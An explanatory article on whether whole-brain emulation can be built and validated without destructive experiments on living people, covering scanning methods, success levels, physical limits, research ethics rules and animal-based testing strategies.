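# Whole-brain emulation: whether it can be built and tested without destructive experiments on living people

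## What a brain emulation is and what testing one means

Whole-brain emulation is the proposed technique of scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a software model that behaves as the original would because it reproduces the same internal processes. Popular writing usually calls it mind uploading. Some neuroscientists want it for research, where they could experiment freely on a brain in software, and doctors might test treatments on it before giving them to patients. Others hope to make back-up copies of people, or expect emulated workers who can be copied to transform the economy. Nobody has yet demonstrated a validated emulation of any animal's brain, not even that of a roundworm with 302 neurons.

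Most of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote after a workshop of experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's definitions and surveys what has changed since.

### Neurons, synapses and what a wiring map leaves out

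Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the nervous system. A neuron collects incoming signals on branches called dendrites. If these signals push the voltage across its outer membrane far enough, it sends a short electrical pulse, called a spike, along another branch, the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse, where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes that cell more likely to spike (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on the 2008 estimate, something like a million billion synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them.

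Such a map leaves out a lot. How strongly one neuron drives another depends partly on the receptors at the synapse, and how readily a neuron fires depends on its ion channels, the protein pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Quantities like synaptic strength and excitability are called functional parameters, and a model needs a value for each. An anatomist can guess some of them from shape alone. For example, a synapse from a smooth neuron of a certain form is probably inhibitory. Extra labelling can supply others. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025), by Lichtman, Engert and colleagues, combined the wiring of a larval zebrafish with fluorescent markers for excitatory and inhibitory cells to annotate more than 40,000 neurons. But electron microscopy, the usual way of making a connectome, records very little about molecules, and Zanichelli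 and colleagues still consider the step from structure to function unsolved.

### Scanning, interpreting, running

Emulation begins with a scan that must resolve the thinnest axons and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit. These can measure 50 nanometres or less. The 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which in practice meant electron microscopy. To image a brain this way, technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove it and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick.

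Scanning even a fruit fly's central nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed, takes a lot of work. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), from the British research funder UKRI, describes how researchers cut one into 66 pieces. They scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth of the width of a human hair, and scanned again. The scanning took seven electron microscopes a year.

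Scanning of this kind destroys the original, so nobody can examine it again. Non-destructive methods such as EEG and functional MRI do not resolve single neurons. X-ray microscopes come closer, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted that at 50-nanometre resolution they deliver more than enough radiation to kill yeast cells. Expansion microscopy, a newer technique, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. It keeps the molecular labels that electron microscopy loses, but it also works on dead, fixed tissue.

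A scan also captures the brain's structure but not its activity. Anything held only as ongoing firing, such as the contents of working memory, is lost, so Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulated person to have amnesia for the period just before the scan. They did not expect a greater loss, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped for a time.

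In the next stage, interpretation, software corrects the distortions that cutting introduced, fills in lost data and traces each neuron from section to section. Human proofreaders then correct its mistakes. Further steps identify synapses and cell types, estimate the functional parameters and store everything in a database. Gaps in the connectome start to matter at this stage because the software has to put a number in every field, even where the scan provides no evidence for one.

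The last step is to run the model. This also requires a simulated body and some kind of environment, because an observer can judge little from a brain with no input and no muscles. But the body complicates testing. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that a new emulation may need time to learn to use an unfamiliar body, so early clumsiness would not by itself show that anything was wrong with the brain model.

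### Emulation and simulation

As the terms are used here, a simulation reproduces only some properties of a brain, typically its outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, changes under an input I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and gives an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

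Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led that project, told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, in May 2026 that large language models are in a sense "brain simulators", because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. A test of outputs alone can therefore pass a model that is not an emulation.

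The paper that proposes the strict definition also notes a problem with it. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. A perfect model of a brain would soon drift away from the original, and so, presumably, would a second run of the original. The paper suggests a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done. That seems right, but it makes testing harder. Besides comparing two recordings, a tester has to know how much the original brain varies from one occasion to the next, and can only learn this by measuring it repeatedly while it is alive.

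### Validation and verification

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that the software correctly carries out its model, from validation, which is checking that the model is true of the brain. A program might pass verification by solving the model's equations for an ion channel to ten decimal places, but fail validation because the model gives the neuron twice as many channels as the real one had.

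The 2008 roadmap uses the word validation for both, and lists five things to check: the scanning, the interpretation of the scan, the neuroscientific models, their implementation in code, and the finished emulation. The check on implementation is verification in the sense used here, and it needs no brain, nor do some checks on interpretation. For example, NETMORPH, a program that grows artificial neurons, can produce a network whose structure is known exactly. Researchers cut this network into virtual slices, run the reconstruction method on them and check whether the result matches the original. A known correct answer like this is called ground truth.

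The brain itself is the ground truth for the finished emulation. Recordings of its activity help to set the functional parameters that the scan did not reveal, and they also provide the standard that the model has to meet. Testers must hold some recordings back, because data used to set the parameters cannot also serve as a fair test of the model. Passive recording is often not enough to determine the parameters, so Zanichelli and colleagues also ask for perturbation experiments, in which researchers stimulate, silence or remove part of the nervous system and record what changes. In animals they often do this with optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light.

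### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom defined ordered levels of success for brain emulation, because "Does it work?" is too coarse a question.

| Success level | What it is | What its makers would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions | Structure, chemistry and dynamics accurate at that scale |
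| 1b. Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution image of a whole brain | Enough resolution and information to relate structure to function |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined | A one-to-one match between objects in the scan and objects in the model |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Small-scale causal dynamics of generally the right kind |
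| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Appropriate responses, long-term change and full learning capacity |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more similar to one particular brain's than to any other's | Correct internal and outward responses, with most of that brain's memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | An emulation that can fill a social role, such as a job | In the limiting case, that people who know the original cannot tell the two apart by their answers |
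| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's | That the emulation is conscious as a human being is |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person | That the original would have reason to care about its future as their own |

The first three entries in the table (1a, 1b and 2) are milestones and not yet emulations, since nothing runs. Sandberg and Bostrom included the last three for completeness, but called them poorly understood and hard to turn into measurements, and concentrated on levels 1 to 5.

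The jump from level 4 to level 5 matters most for testing. A generic emulation has to act like a mouse, so any healthy mouse will do for comparison, but an individual emulation has to act more like the scanned mouse than like another mouse. For animals, the roadmap suggests the simple check of training the animal before the scan and seeing whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Someone who knew the animal should also be able to recognise it in the emulation. Both checks are useful but narrow, since a model could keep one trained habit and have lost most of the rest.

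### How much detail is enough

No one proposes to track every atom in a brain, so any emulation assumes that the small details can be left out. This works if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its larger-scale activity can be predicted without modelling every smaller-scale detail. Computers have scale separation, since a programmer can predict what a chip will calculate while ignoring the individual electrons. Lasers have it too, but turbulent fluids do not, so predicting their large eddies requires simulating the small ones. It is not obvious which of these a brain resembles. Experimenters have shown that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do sometimes affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains had no scale below which detail could be ignored.

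They set out the possible cut-offs as eleven levels of detail, separate from the success levels in the table. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of abstract computing modules, and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons in which each neuron is a simple unit. Level 5 divides neurons into compartments and adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules involved in metabolism. They estimate that emulating a human brain requires about ten million billion state variables at level 5 and a hundred times as many at level 6.

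An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two suspected that early emulations would need level 8 or 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes. John Fiala, who had proposed the scale, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would probably take at least level 4; others said level 5. These are guesses by a few well-informed people (the roadmap names thirteen participants) and should be treated as little more than that. Better evidence would come from building models of the same piece of brain at several levels and finding the coarsest one that still matches the tissue.

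The guess is still used as a working assumption. In the web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation", which corresponds to about level 4, as a model that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate synaptic connectome, distinguishes cell types, and uses at least simple spiking units running at the speed of real spikes. A model that meets this definition is only a candidate, and how faithful it is remains a separate question. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it still open which biological details faithfulness requires.

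### What researchers have mapped, recorded and modelled

As of 2026, complete synaptic wiring maps exist only for very small animals. There are about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and Zanichelli and colleagues report recordings from roughly half of its neurons at once and models that reproduce some basic behaviours. In June, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* (2026) reported a map of an adult fruit fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons. A map of a male fly, described by UKRI, followed in September, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Researchers already run simple models of the whole fly brain. In larval zebrafish, they have recorded about 80 per cent of the brain and imaged all of it at synaptic resolution, though annotators at Janelia, an American research campus, expected to spend about 35 person-years proofreading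 one such map. The mouse has 70 million neurons, and the largest dense reconstruction contains about 120,000, in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Imaging can follow about a million mouse cortical neurons at once, and models cover particular regions. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has yet recorded every neuron of any animal's brain at once.

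One of the zebrafish datasets comes close to what a proper test would need. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra-Regions* (2026), a Harvard conference abstract, describes showing a single fish a series of visual stimuli while recording its neurons and the output to its muscles, then reconstructing that same fish's whole brain by electron microscopy. The recordings had to come first because no more activity can be recorded once the brain has been sliced.

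Testing an emulation is mostly a matter of planning for a fish larva, but it is much more awkward for a person. Researchers can check a parts list or a scan on dead tissue, and they can compare a species-generic emulation with any willing member of the species. An individual emulation has to match one particular brain, so the evidence has to come from that brain while its owner is alive, and the methods that resolve single neurons are invasive. The remaining question is which of these levels researchers can test, on whom, and with how much harm to the subject.

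## The view that emulation needs tests no living person could undergo

The most pessimistic view of individual emulation is that nobody could survive providing the evidence needed to test it. The case for this view has four steps:

1. A scan does not reveal every functional parameter, so researchers have to find the missing values by disturbing neurons and recording what changes.
2. A model can match a person's behaviour for the wrong reasons, so researchers also have to compare its internal activity with the original's.
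3. Each test changes a living brain, and nobody can return it to its earlier state, so no two tests start from the same place.
4. The only scans that resolve synapses destroy the brain, so the original no longer exists by the time there is a copy to compare with it.

The argument depends on several obstacles in combination. No single one is enough, but each blocks the obvious way around another. If a scan left its subject unharmed, researchers could go back to the person whenever the copy did something odd. If dead tissue revealed every parameter, they would not need to disturb anyone's neurons. The argument applies mainly to copies of particular people, because researchers building a species-generic emulation can scan one animal and test another.

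### Why watching a brain is not enough

Suppose two neurons, A and B, often fire together. A might drive B, B might drive A, or a third neuron might drive both. An experimenter may never be able to tell these cases apart just by watching, but can do so by stimulating A and seeing whether B follows.

The same problem exists for whole networks. In a simple linear model, the activity of n neurons at time t is a list of numbers x(t), and the next moment's activity is x(t+1) = Wx(t), where W is an n-by-n table of connection strengths. If the brain shows only k independent patterns of activity during the recording, adding to W any table D that gives zero for each of those patterns produces a model that fits the recording equally well. This leaves n(n − k) numbers undetermined. Two models can therefore fit every recorded moment but make different predictions once something pushes the brain into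 a pattern it did not show before. A connectome helps a great deal because it sets most of the entries in W to zero. But real neurons are noisy and nonlinear, and no recording includes all of them, so researchers still need perturbation experiments.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so stimulating each one once, at one per second, would take about 2,700 years. Stimulating every pair of neurons once at the same rate, to see how their effects combine, would take more than 100 trillion years.

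These numbers are less decisive than they look, because they apply only if the experimenter tests one neuron (or one pair) at a time. Equipment that could stimulate a million neurons every second would take one day to go through the whole brain. The main difficulty is interpreting the results when the experimenter stimulates many neurons together. If a thousand neurons fire at once and a distant one responds, the experimenter has to repeat the test with different combinations to find out which of them caused the response. One pulse per neuron is also far too few, because synapses are unreliable and a neuron may respond differently when the person is asleep. Ten repeats in each of five conditions would multiply the work by fifty.

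The simple calculation leaves out a lot, even for small animals. At one neuron per second, a pass through the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* takes five minutes, and researchers have proposed mapping that animal's responses neuron by neuron. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, which would take 28 hours, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider perturbing them all systematically intractable within the brief larval stage.

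The argument is most open to attack here. If neurons of the same type have similar parameters, researchers could stimulate a sample and estimate the rest, which would shorten the 2,700 years to a manageable length. Whether this would work depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour its visible structure predicts, which a later section examines.

### Comparing the inside of the copy with the inside of the original

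Recording every neuron is hard even in animals whose skulls researchers can open. In mice, the method that follows up to a million cortical neurons takes only two images a second, while some mouse neurons fire 50 times a second or more. Voltage imaging is fast enough to catch individual spikes. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite a mouse experiment that used it to record just over 300 spiking neurons at 400 images a second for a little more than 20 minutes.

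Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that a person could be emulated from a recording of everything they see, hear and do, without examining the inside of the brain, because the recording would contain too little information. They estimated that a lifetime of such recording would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, spread among 10²² possible connections, so the recording would provide less than two bits per synapse. If the wiring followed no pattern, just listing which connections exist would take about 28 bits per synapse. Real wiring does follow patterns, so the true requirement is lower, but most of the bits in a life recording describe the world rather than the brain.

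The brain also changes while researchers are measuring it. Even a fruit fly habituates to a repeated stimulus, so it is slightly different at the tenth presentation than at the first. A person remembers the earlier tests, gets bored and guesses what the experimenter wants. Repeated measurements therefore mix the brain's natural variation with changes that the measurements caused. Researchers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but they cannot reset the living brain. Neuroscientists routinely deal with changes caused by measurement by averaging over many trials and varying their order. Step 3 therefore rules out an exact comparison of two brains from identical starting states, but not a statistical one.

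When scanning destroys the original brain, researchers lose more than one last recording, because they can no longer investigate the model's errors by measuring that brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulation as a loop in which researchers use a model's errors to decide what to measure next. Researchers studying flies can continue the loop with another fly, but for one person's brain it stops at the scan. Testers therefore have to choose all their questions before they have seen the model make a mistake. If the emulated person later has an odd fear of dogs, the testers can only search old recordings and ask the family.

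### Scanning a living brain

A scan that left the original person unharmed would solve most of this problem. Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in an appendix and named four requirements. The scanner must handle moving tissue. It must work across more than 150 millimetres, the width of an intact brain, or else enter the brain. It must not deposit enough energy or dye to hurt the subject, and it must not alter the mental state it records.

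Movement alone is a serious problem for scanning a living brain. In cats, each pulse of the arteries shifts brain tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres for about a third of a second, and breathing shifts it by 300 to 950 micrometres. The thinnest structures that a scan must resolve are about 50 nanometres across, so one heartbeat moves them 2,200 to 5,300 times their own width. The tissue stays still for as little as 5 to 20 milliseconds at a time. The researchers who measured this suggested putting the animal on a heart bypass machine that pumps blood without a pulse. This would reduce the movement, but the procedure is invasive.

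Sandberg and Bostrom thought that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was the only method working from outside the skull that could meet the requirements even in principle. MRI detects signals mainly from the hydrogen in water, and a water molecule drifts several micrometres in ten milliseconds, which blurs the image. The roadmap gives 7.7 micrometres as the finest resolution that this allows, which is about the size of a small cell body and far too coarse for a synapse.

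The limit is not absolute. A footnote in the roadmap mentions an image with a resolution of about 3.5 micrometres, which experimenters obtained in 30 hours with tiny receiver coils and very strong magnetic gradients. But each doubling of resolution divides the signal-to-noise ratio by eight. Going from 7.7 micrometres to 50 nanometres is a factor of 154 in each direction, so each point in the image would give about 3.7 million times less signal. Averaging repeated scans improves the ratio only with the square root of the time spent, so making up the difference by averaging alone would take about 13 trillion times as long.

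Later imaging of living people has not come close to these limits. In 2024, French researchers used an 11.7-tesla scanner, far stronger than those used in hospitals, to image volunteers' brains at a resolution of 0.2 millimetres in slices one millimetre thick. At the density of the human sample in the previous section, each point in such an image covers about 640 neurons.

The impressive gains since 2008 have come from other methods. Zanichelli and colleagues report X-ray images with a resolution finer than 40 nanometres, enough to show individual synapses, but the experimenters had frozen the tissue and embedded it in a radiation-resistant resin. Infrared microscopes can show single cells in a living mouse, but even three-photon microscopy, which reaches deepest, images only the outer 1 to 1.3 millimetres of the brain. These gains apply either to dead tissue or to living tissue near the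 brain's surface, so the obstacle that the roadmap described remains.

### Probes inside the brain, and replacing it piece by piece

If no instrument can image the brain in enough detail from outside, perhaps many small ones could do it from inside. Researchers have already put MRI coils on the tips of endoscopes to image the gut, and a similar device might travel through the brain's larger blood vessels. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unlikely that every part of the brain lies close enough to such a vessel. They also considered a more radical proposal, in which a trillion nanomachines, about a dozen per neuron, would settle in or on the neurons and record their activity. A network of fibres would carry the data out at 10¹⁸ bits a second.

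Nobody has built anything like this, so the estimates come from physical limits. The least reassuring estimate is that the fibre network would occupy 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the volume of blood in the brain, and might obstruct the flow if it ran through the vessels. Recording activity may also not be enough to work out the wiring, and the machines might have to trace the connections physically or probe inside the cells. The roadmap concludes that nobody yet knows enough about how such machines would interact with tissue to say whether the method is feasible, and that the prospects for non-destructive scanning in general "do not look good at present". That still seems fair. No known law forbids the machines, but a plan that depends on them still has to solve the problem of how to make them work.

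Gradual replacement, an idea popularised by the roboticist Hans Moravec, avoids a single fatal scan. Surgeons or machines would replace the brain one small piece at a time with artificial parts that exchange the same signals with their neighbours, until no biological tissue remained. The artificial system would then hold the brain's information, which its makers could copy elsewhere.

This approach is attractive as a way of testing because each new part faces a demanding test in having to work among living neurons, and the person can report what has changed. But a fault that would be a failed test in a laboratory would here injure the person's brain, and the biological piece would already be gone. Small errors might also escape notice, because brains compensate for damage and because someone whose memory or judgement has altered may be a poor witness to the change. By the end, the original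 brain is gone, as it would be after slicing.

Gradual replacement would also need equipment that could measure a living, changing brain and connect to it seamlessly at a scale below a micrometre while the brain kept working. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that anyone with such equipment could use it to take a brain apart and scan it, which is easier. They therefore did not expect gradual replacement to produce the first emulation, though people might come to prefer it later.

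### Whether physics forbids a harmless copy

So far the obstacles have been problems with instruments. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, asks whether physics itself could be an obstacle. He imagines a machine that copies all the information in a person's brain that is relevant to behaviour, without harming the person, and asks whether it could exist. From then on, an observer with the copy could predict the person in the way that physicists predict a radioactive atom. Physicists cannot say when the atom will decay, but they can give the correct odds.

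Aaronson calls a system predictable if some technology, however advanced, could learn enough about it, without destroying it, to give accurate probabilities for its future behaviour. He quotes a 1932 lecture in which the physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem that measuring a living thing might destroy it. Bohr said that we would doubtless kill an animal if we tried to work out what each single atom contributes to its vital functions.

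The possible obstacle is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which states that no physical process can exactly copy an unknown quantum state while leaving the original unchanged. An exact copy of a living brain, down to the last particle, is therefore impossible. But emulation doesn't require one. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*, an account of one of Aaronson's talks, notes that the theorem matters only as far as thinking relies on quantum effects. A computer could still predict most of the choices of a mind that runs mainly on classical physics.

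Aaronson argues that a harmless copy would be possible if the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale properties that hold everything relevant to memory and thought and behave like an ordinary digital computation. Smaller quantum events could still disturb these properties, but only as random noise with known probabilities. Every emulation project already assumes a similar separation of scales.

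The assumption could fail if the brain amplifies microscopic events. Aaronson describes a chain of events that starts when an electron in the brain absorbs a single photon. The electron nudges a few molecules near a sodium channel, the channel opens, the neuron fires, and eventually the person makes a different decision. Nobody knows whether such chains occur, or whether they take seconds or days.

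Ordinary quantum randomness, even if it does occur in the brain, would not defeat an emulation, since a model that gets the odds right behaves as the original might have. Aaronson's argument requires events to which no outside observer could assign any odds at all. He suggests that these might trace back to quantum states left over from the early universe, with nothing measurable in between. He remains sceptical of this picture and claims only that physics has not excluded it. He also disagrees with the more familiar claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In an interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains, he agreed with the standard criticisms of Roger Penrose's version of that claim, including the lack of any evidence that microtubules, the structures it proposes, matter to brain function.

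Aaronson's question is a good one, but the possible obstacle only weakly supports the pessimistic view. An individual emulation has to resemble one brain more than any other, and it might do so even if a few of that person's decisions could not be predicted. The question also shows why testing and copying are hard to separate. Aaronson asks whether someone trying to predict a brain may first replace each neuron with an equivalent microchip, and then how anyone would decide that the chip was equivalent. Without an answer, researchers replacing neurons gradually could not know when they had succeeded.

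### What surgeons record from living patients

Doctors already record individual neurons in living people. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes in the brain for a week or two to find where the seizures begin. Some of these electrodes carry fine wires that typically record a few dozen neurons in each patient.

Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, do better. In 2022, a team at Massachusetts General Hospital reported recording more than 200 neurons at once in patients having brain surgery. Researchers in San Francisco later used the probes to record a total of 685 neurons in eight patients while studying how the brain encodes speech. These recordings last for minutes because the operation has to continue.

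Implanted brain–computer interfaces, which allow paralysed people to control a computer, stay in place for months or years. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. A device from Paradromics, which surgeons first placed in a patient in 2025, has 421. An electrode may detect several neurons or none. If every electrode on the Neuralink implant detected two, the implant would record about one in 42 million of the brain's neurons. Recording a whole human brain with Neuropixels would require about 430 million probes, at 200 neurons per probe.

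Stimulation is even less precise. Surgeons often apply current to an awake patient's brain to find the areas needed for speech before they cut, but this excites a great many neurons at once. Optogenetics can target chosen cells, but it requires adding a foreign gene to those cells and delivering light to them.

Such recordings are valuable for checking parts of a model, and patients, unlike mice, can describe what they experience. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future, even as connectomes of those brains become feasible. Progress in mapping will therefore make the mismatch worse for a while, by adding wiring data that has no matching activity data.

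### What the rules on human experiments allow

Researchers make nearly all these recordings in people who needed an operation or an implant anyway, partly because of the law. Under the Common Rule, which governs research that US federal agencies conduct or support, a review board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, where appropriate by using procedures that subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The Food and Drug Administration applies similar rules to trials of experimental devices, including trials funded by private companies.

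The Nuremberg Code is more explicit about lethal experiments. American judges set it out in 1947, in their judgment on doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi Germany. It makes voluntary consent essential, gives subjects the right to stop, and rules out any experiment that researchers have reason to expect will cause death or disabling injury. The only exception to that last rule, which the Code qualifies with "perhaps", is for experiments in which the physicians also serve as subjects. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, states that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of participants. Ethics committees and legislators around the world have drawn on both documents, though neither is a statute.

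All three sets of rules require consent and separately limit risk, so even a fully informed, eager volunteer cannot authorise a fatal experiment such as destructive scanning. In most legal systems, consent is also no defence to killing someone.

Terminal illness makes more of a difference, because a dying patient has fewer years to lose. Review boards already accept greater risks in trials of cancer drugs for people who have run out of other treatments. A board might approve weeks of extra recording in a dying volunteer if the procedure caused little pain, but opening the skull to insert thousands of probes that offer the patient nothing would be much harder to justify. Some countries and US states also allow doctors to help a terminally ill adult to die, but these laws exist to let patients end their suffering and do not make a fatal scan acceptable as research. The legal position is quite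 different if the scan takes place after the patient has died, because the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual.

Abolishing all these rules would help less than one might expect, because researchers who scanned a willing person to death would still have no original to test afterwards. The rules also prevent months of invasive stimulation in a healthy volunteer before the scan, which might be informative.

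### Impossible, impractical or forbidden

The obstacles differ in kind, and only some of them could yield to better equipment.

| What a tester might want | Main obstacle | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact quantum copy of a living brain that leaves the original intact | Physically impossible | Nothing, but emulation needs such a copy only if the brain lacks scale separation |
| A living brain returned exactly to an earlier state | Physically impossible by restoring a saved copy, since saving one would break the no-cloning theorem | Nothing for an exact reset; testers can average over repeated trials instead |
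| Synapses imaged from outside a living person's skull | Impractical to an extreme degree with MRI; X-rays would deliver a harmful dose | A new physical method, or probes inside the brain |
| Every neuron stimulated and recorded in one person | Impractical, and forbidden with present surgical methods | Far more parallel and much gentler probes, or evidence that a sample is enough |
| A destructive scan of a living volunteer | Forbidden, though technicians can already fix and slice brains | A change in the law, or a scan after natural death |

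The entries that physics settles permanently matter least, because a useful comparison doesn't require an exact quantum copy or a perfect reset. The fourth entry is the most damaging, because no one with current or foreseeable tools can measure a whole human brain in enough detail to set all its parameters and then check the result, and no review board would let them try. The pessimists are therefore right about any plan that takes all its evidence from the person to be copied. But they have not shown that the evidence must come from that person, or that the missing values vary too much between individuals for other brains to supply them.

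## The view that animals, donated tissue and preserved brains are enough

Many people who hope to build emulations accept that nobody can measure every neuron in a living person, but argue that an emulation doesn't require it. In their view, researchers can learn how each type of neuron and synapse generally behaves from animals and donated human tissue. A scan made after death could supply the details specific to one person, including which neurons they have, how those neurons connect and how large each synapse is.

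Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist at Janelia who founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, made this case in a 2015 open letter to Michael Hendricks, a McGill University biologist who studies the worm *C. elegans*. Hendricks had argued in *MIT Technology Review* that a wiring map is not enough to simulate a nervous system. He pointed out that biologists had had the worm's map for 30 years and still could not simulate the worm.

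### Learning how the parts work

*Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* attributed this to ignorance of how the worm's neurons and synapses function. Hayworth expected decades of "side" experiments to supply the missing knowledge. For example, a researcher might record two connected neurons in a slice of mouse cortex, measure how strongly one drives the other, and then image the synapse between them with an electron microscope. After enough repetitions, she would know how the size of a synapse relates to its strength in neurons of that type. She could then estimate the strength of a similar synapse in a brain that nobody had recorded.

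The true value of a functional parameter is h(type, shape) + e, where h is a rule that researchers learn from other brains and e is the rule's error for the brain being emulated. Hayworth's argument works if e is small or if the brain tolerates it.

Hayworth thought that neuroscientists already had parts of h. They know that the fibres carrying visual signals from the thalamus into the cortex excite their targets, and he expected a good enough map of a retina to reveal whether a given output cell responds to a bright spot or a dark one. He also compared the brain to an artificial neural network, which somebody can copy by reading its connection strengths, even imprecisely. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the programmer already knows the rule that every artificial unit follows and needs only the connection strengths. Hayworth was talking about what neuroscientists might know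 by 2100 or 2200.

Hendricks replied below the letter that he and Hayworth agreed about most things, but he doubted that all learning changes the wiring. He cited an experiment in which worms learned to avoid a taste when one form of the insulin receptor moved to certain synapses. He recalled no evidence that the cells or synapses had changed shape. Another commenter, who was developing a way to preserve brains, thought Hendricks used "connectome" to mean a diagram of which neuron connects to which, while Hayworth used it to mean everything an expert could infer from the electron micrographs. On that reading, the experiment refutes Hayworth only if trained and untrained worms look identical under an electron microscope, and as far as Hendricks knew, nobody had checked. A later section discusses how much even a rich map can predict.

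### From a worm to a human being

If researchers are to get the general knowledge from other brains, they need a way to check whether they have learned it correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow a principle from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who argued that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and experiments that could disprove them. Their sequence of animals partly serves this purpose.

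On this view, work would begin with a partial emulation. Researchers would scan a retina, or a small cluster of neurons from an invertebrate, and build a working model of that same tissue from the scan. The retina is a promising choice because researchers can reach it easily and already have a fair idea of what it does. Success would show that they can deduce function from a scan, at least for that tissue.

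A worm such as *C. elegans* would come next. It has a fixed set of neurons, so researchers can measure a neuron in one worm and use the result for the matching neuron in another. A working emulation would show that scanning, interpretation and simulation work together for a whole nervous system, but it would show little about whether emulation can preserve what makes one animal different from another. An insect or a snail with learned habits would test that better, because researchers could check whether the emulation has kept those habits.

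A mouse or rat emulation would show that the method can handle mammalian brain anatomy. By the roadmap's figures, a mouse has 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human, a cat 3 per cent and a macaque 14 per cent. With larger mammals, researchers could examine how well memories, skills and individual character survive the process, and how safe it is, before anyone tried it on a human brain.

This sequence answers part of the pessimists' case, because researchers can use the mistakes in one mouse emulation to improve the next while a preserved human brain remains in storage. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same worm, fish larva or fly, and test which details a faithful model needs. They add that datasets matching structure to activity in one individual are still exceptionally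 rare.

The step from large mammals to people is the hardest to defend. A monkey cannot report that a childhood memory is gone or that familiar words have lost their meaning, so researchers would first discover some faults in a human emulation, which might suffer from them.

### Teaching an animal before scanning it

The roadmap mentions only briefly that researchers could train an animal, scan it and look for the trained response in the emulation. A convincing version with flies might go like this:

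1. Researchers train some flies to avoid odour A by pairing it with a mild electric shock, and others to avoid odour B. A control group gets the same odours and shocks at unrelated times, so that it has nothing to learn.
2. They wait until the memory no longer depends on ongoing activity, check that each trained fly still has it, and then preserve and scan the brains.
3. A separate team, which does not know which fly belonged to which group, builds an emulation from each scan. It uses functional parameters measured in other flies.
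4. The team puts each emulation in a simulated chamber with both odours, runs it many times with different random noise, and records which odour it avoids.
5. Someone reveals the training records, and the two teams compare them with the results.

Training flies in opposite directions matters because flies might dislike odour A from birth. An emulation that avoided it would then show only that its makers had emulated a typical fly. The probability that the emulations of ten trained flies would all avoid the right odour by chance is 1 in 1,024, and the probability that at least nine would is about 1 in 93. The control emulations should show only whatever preference untrained flies have.

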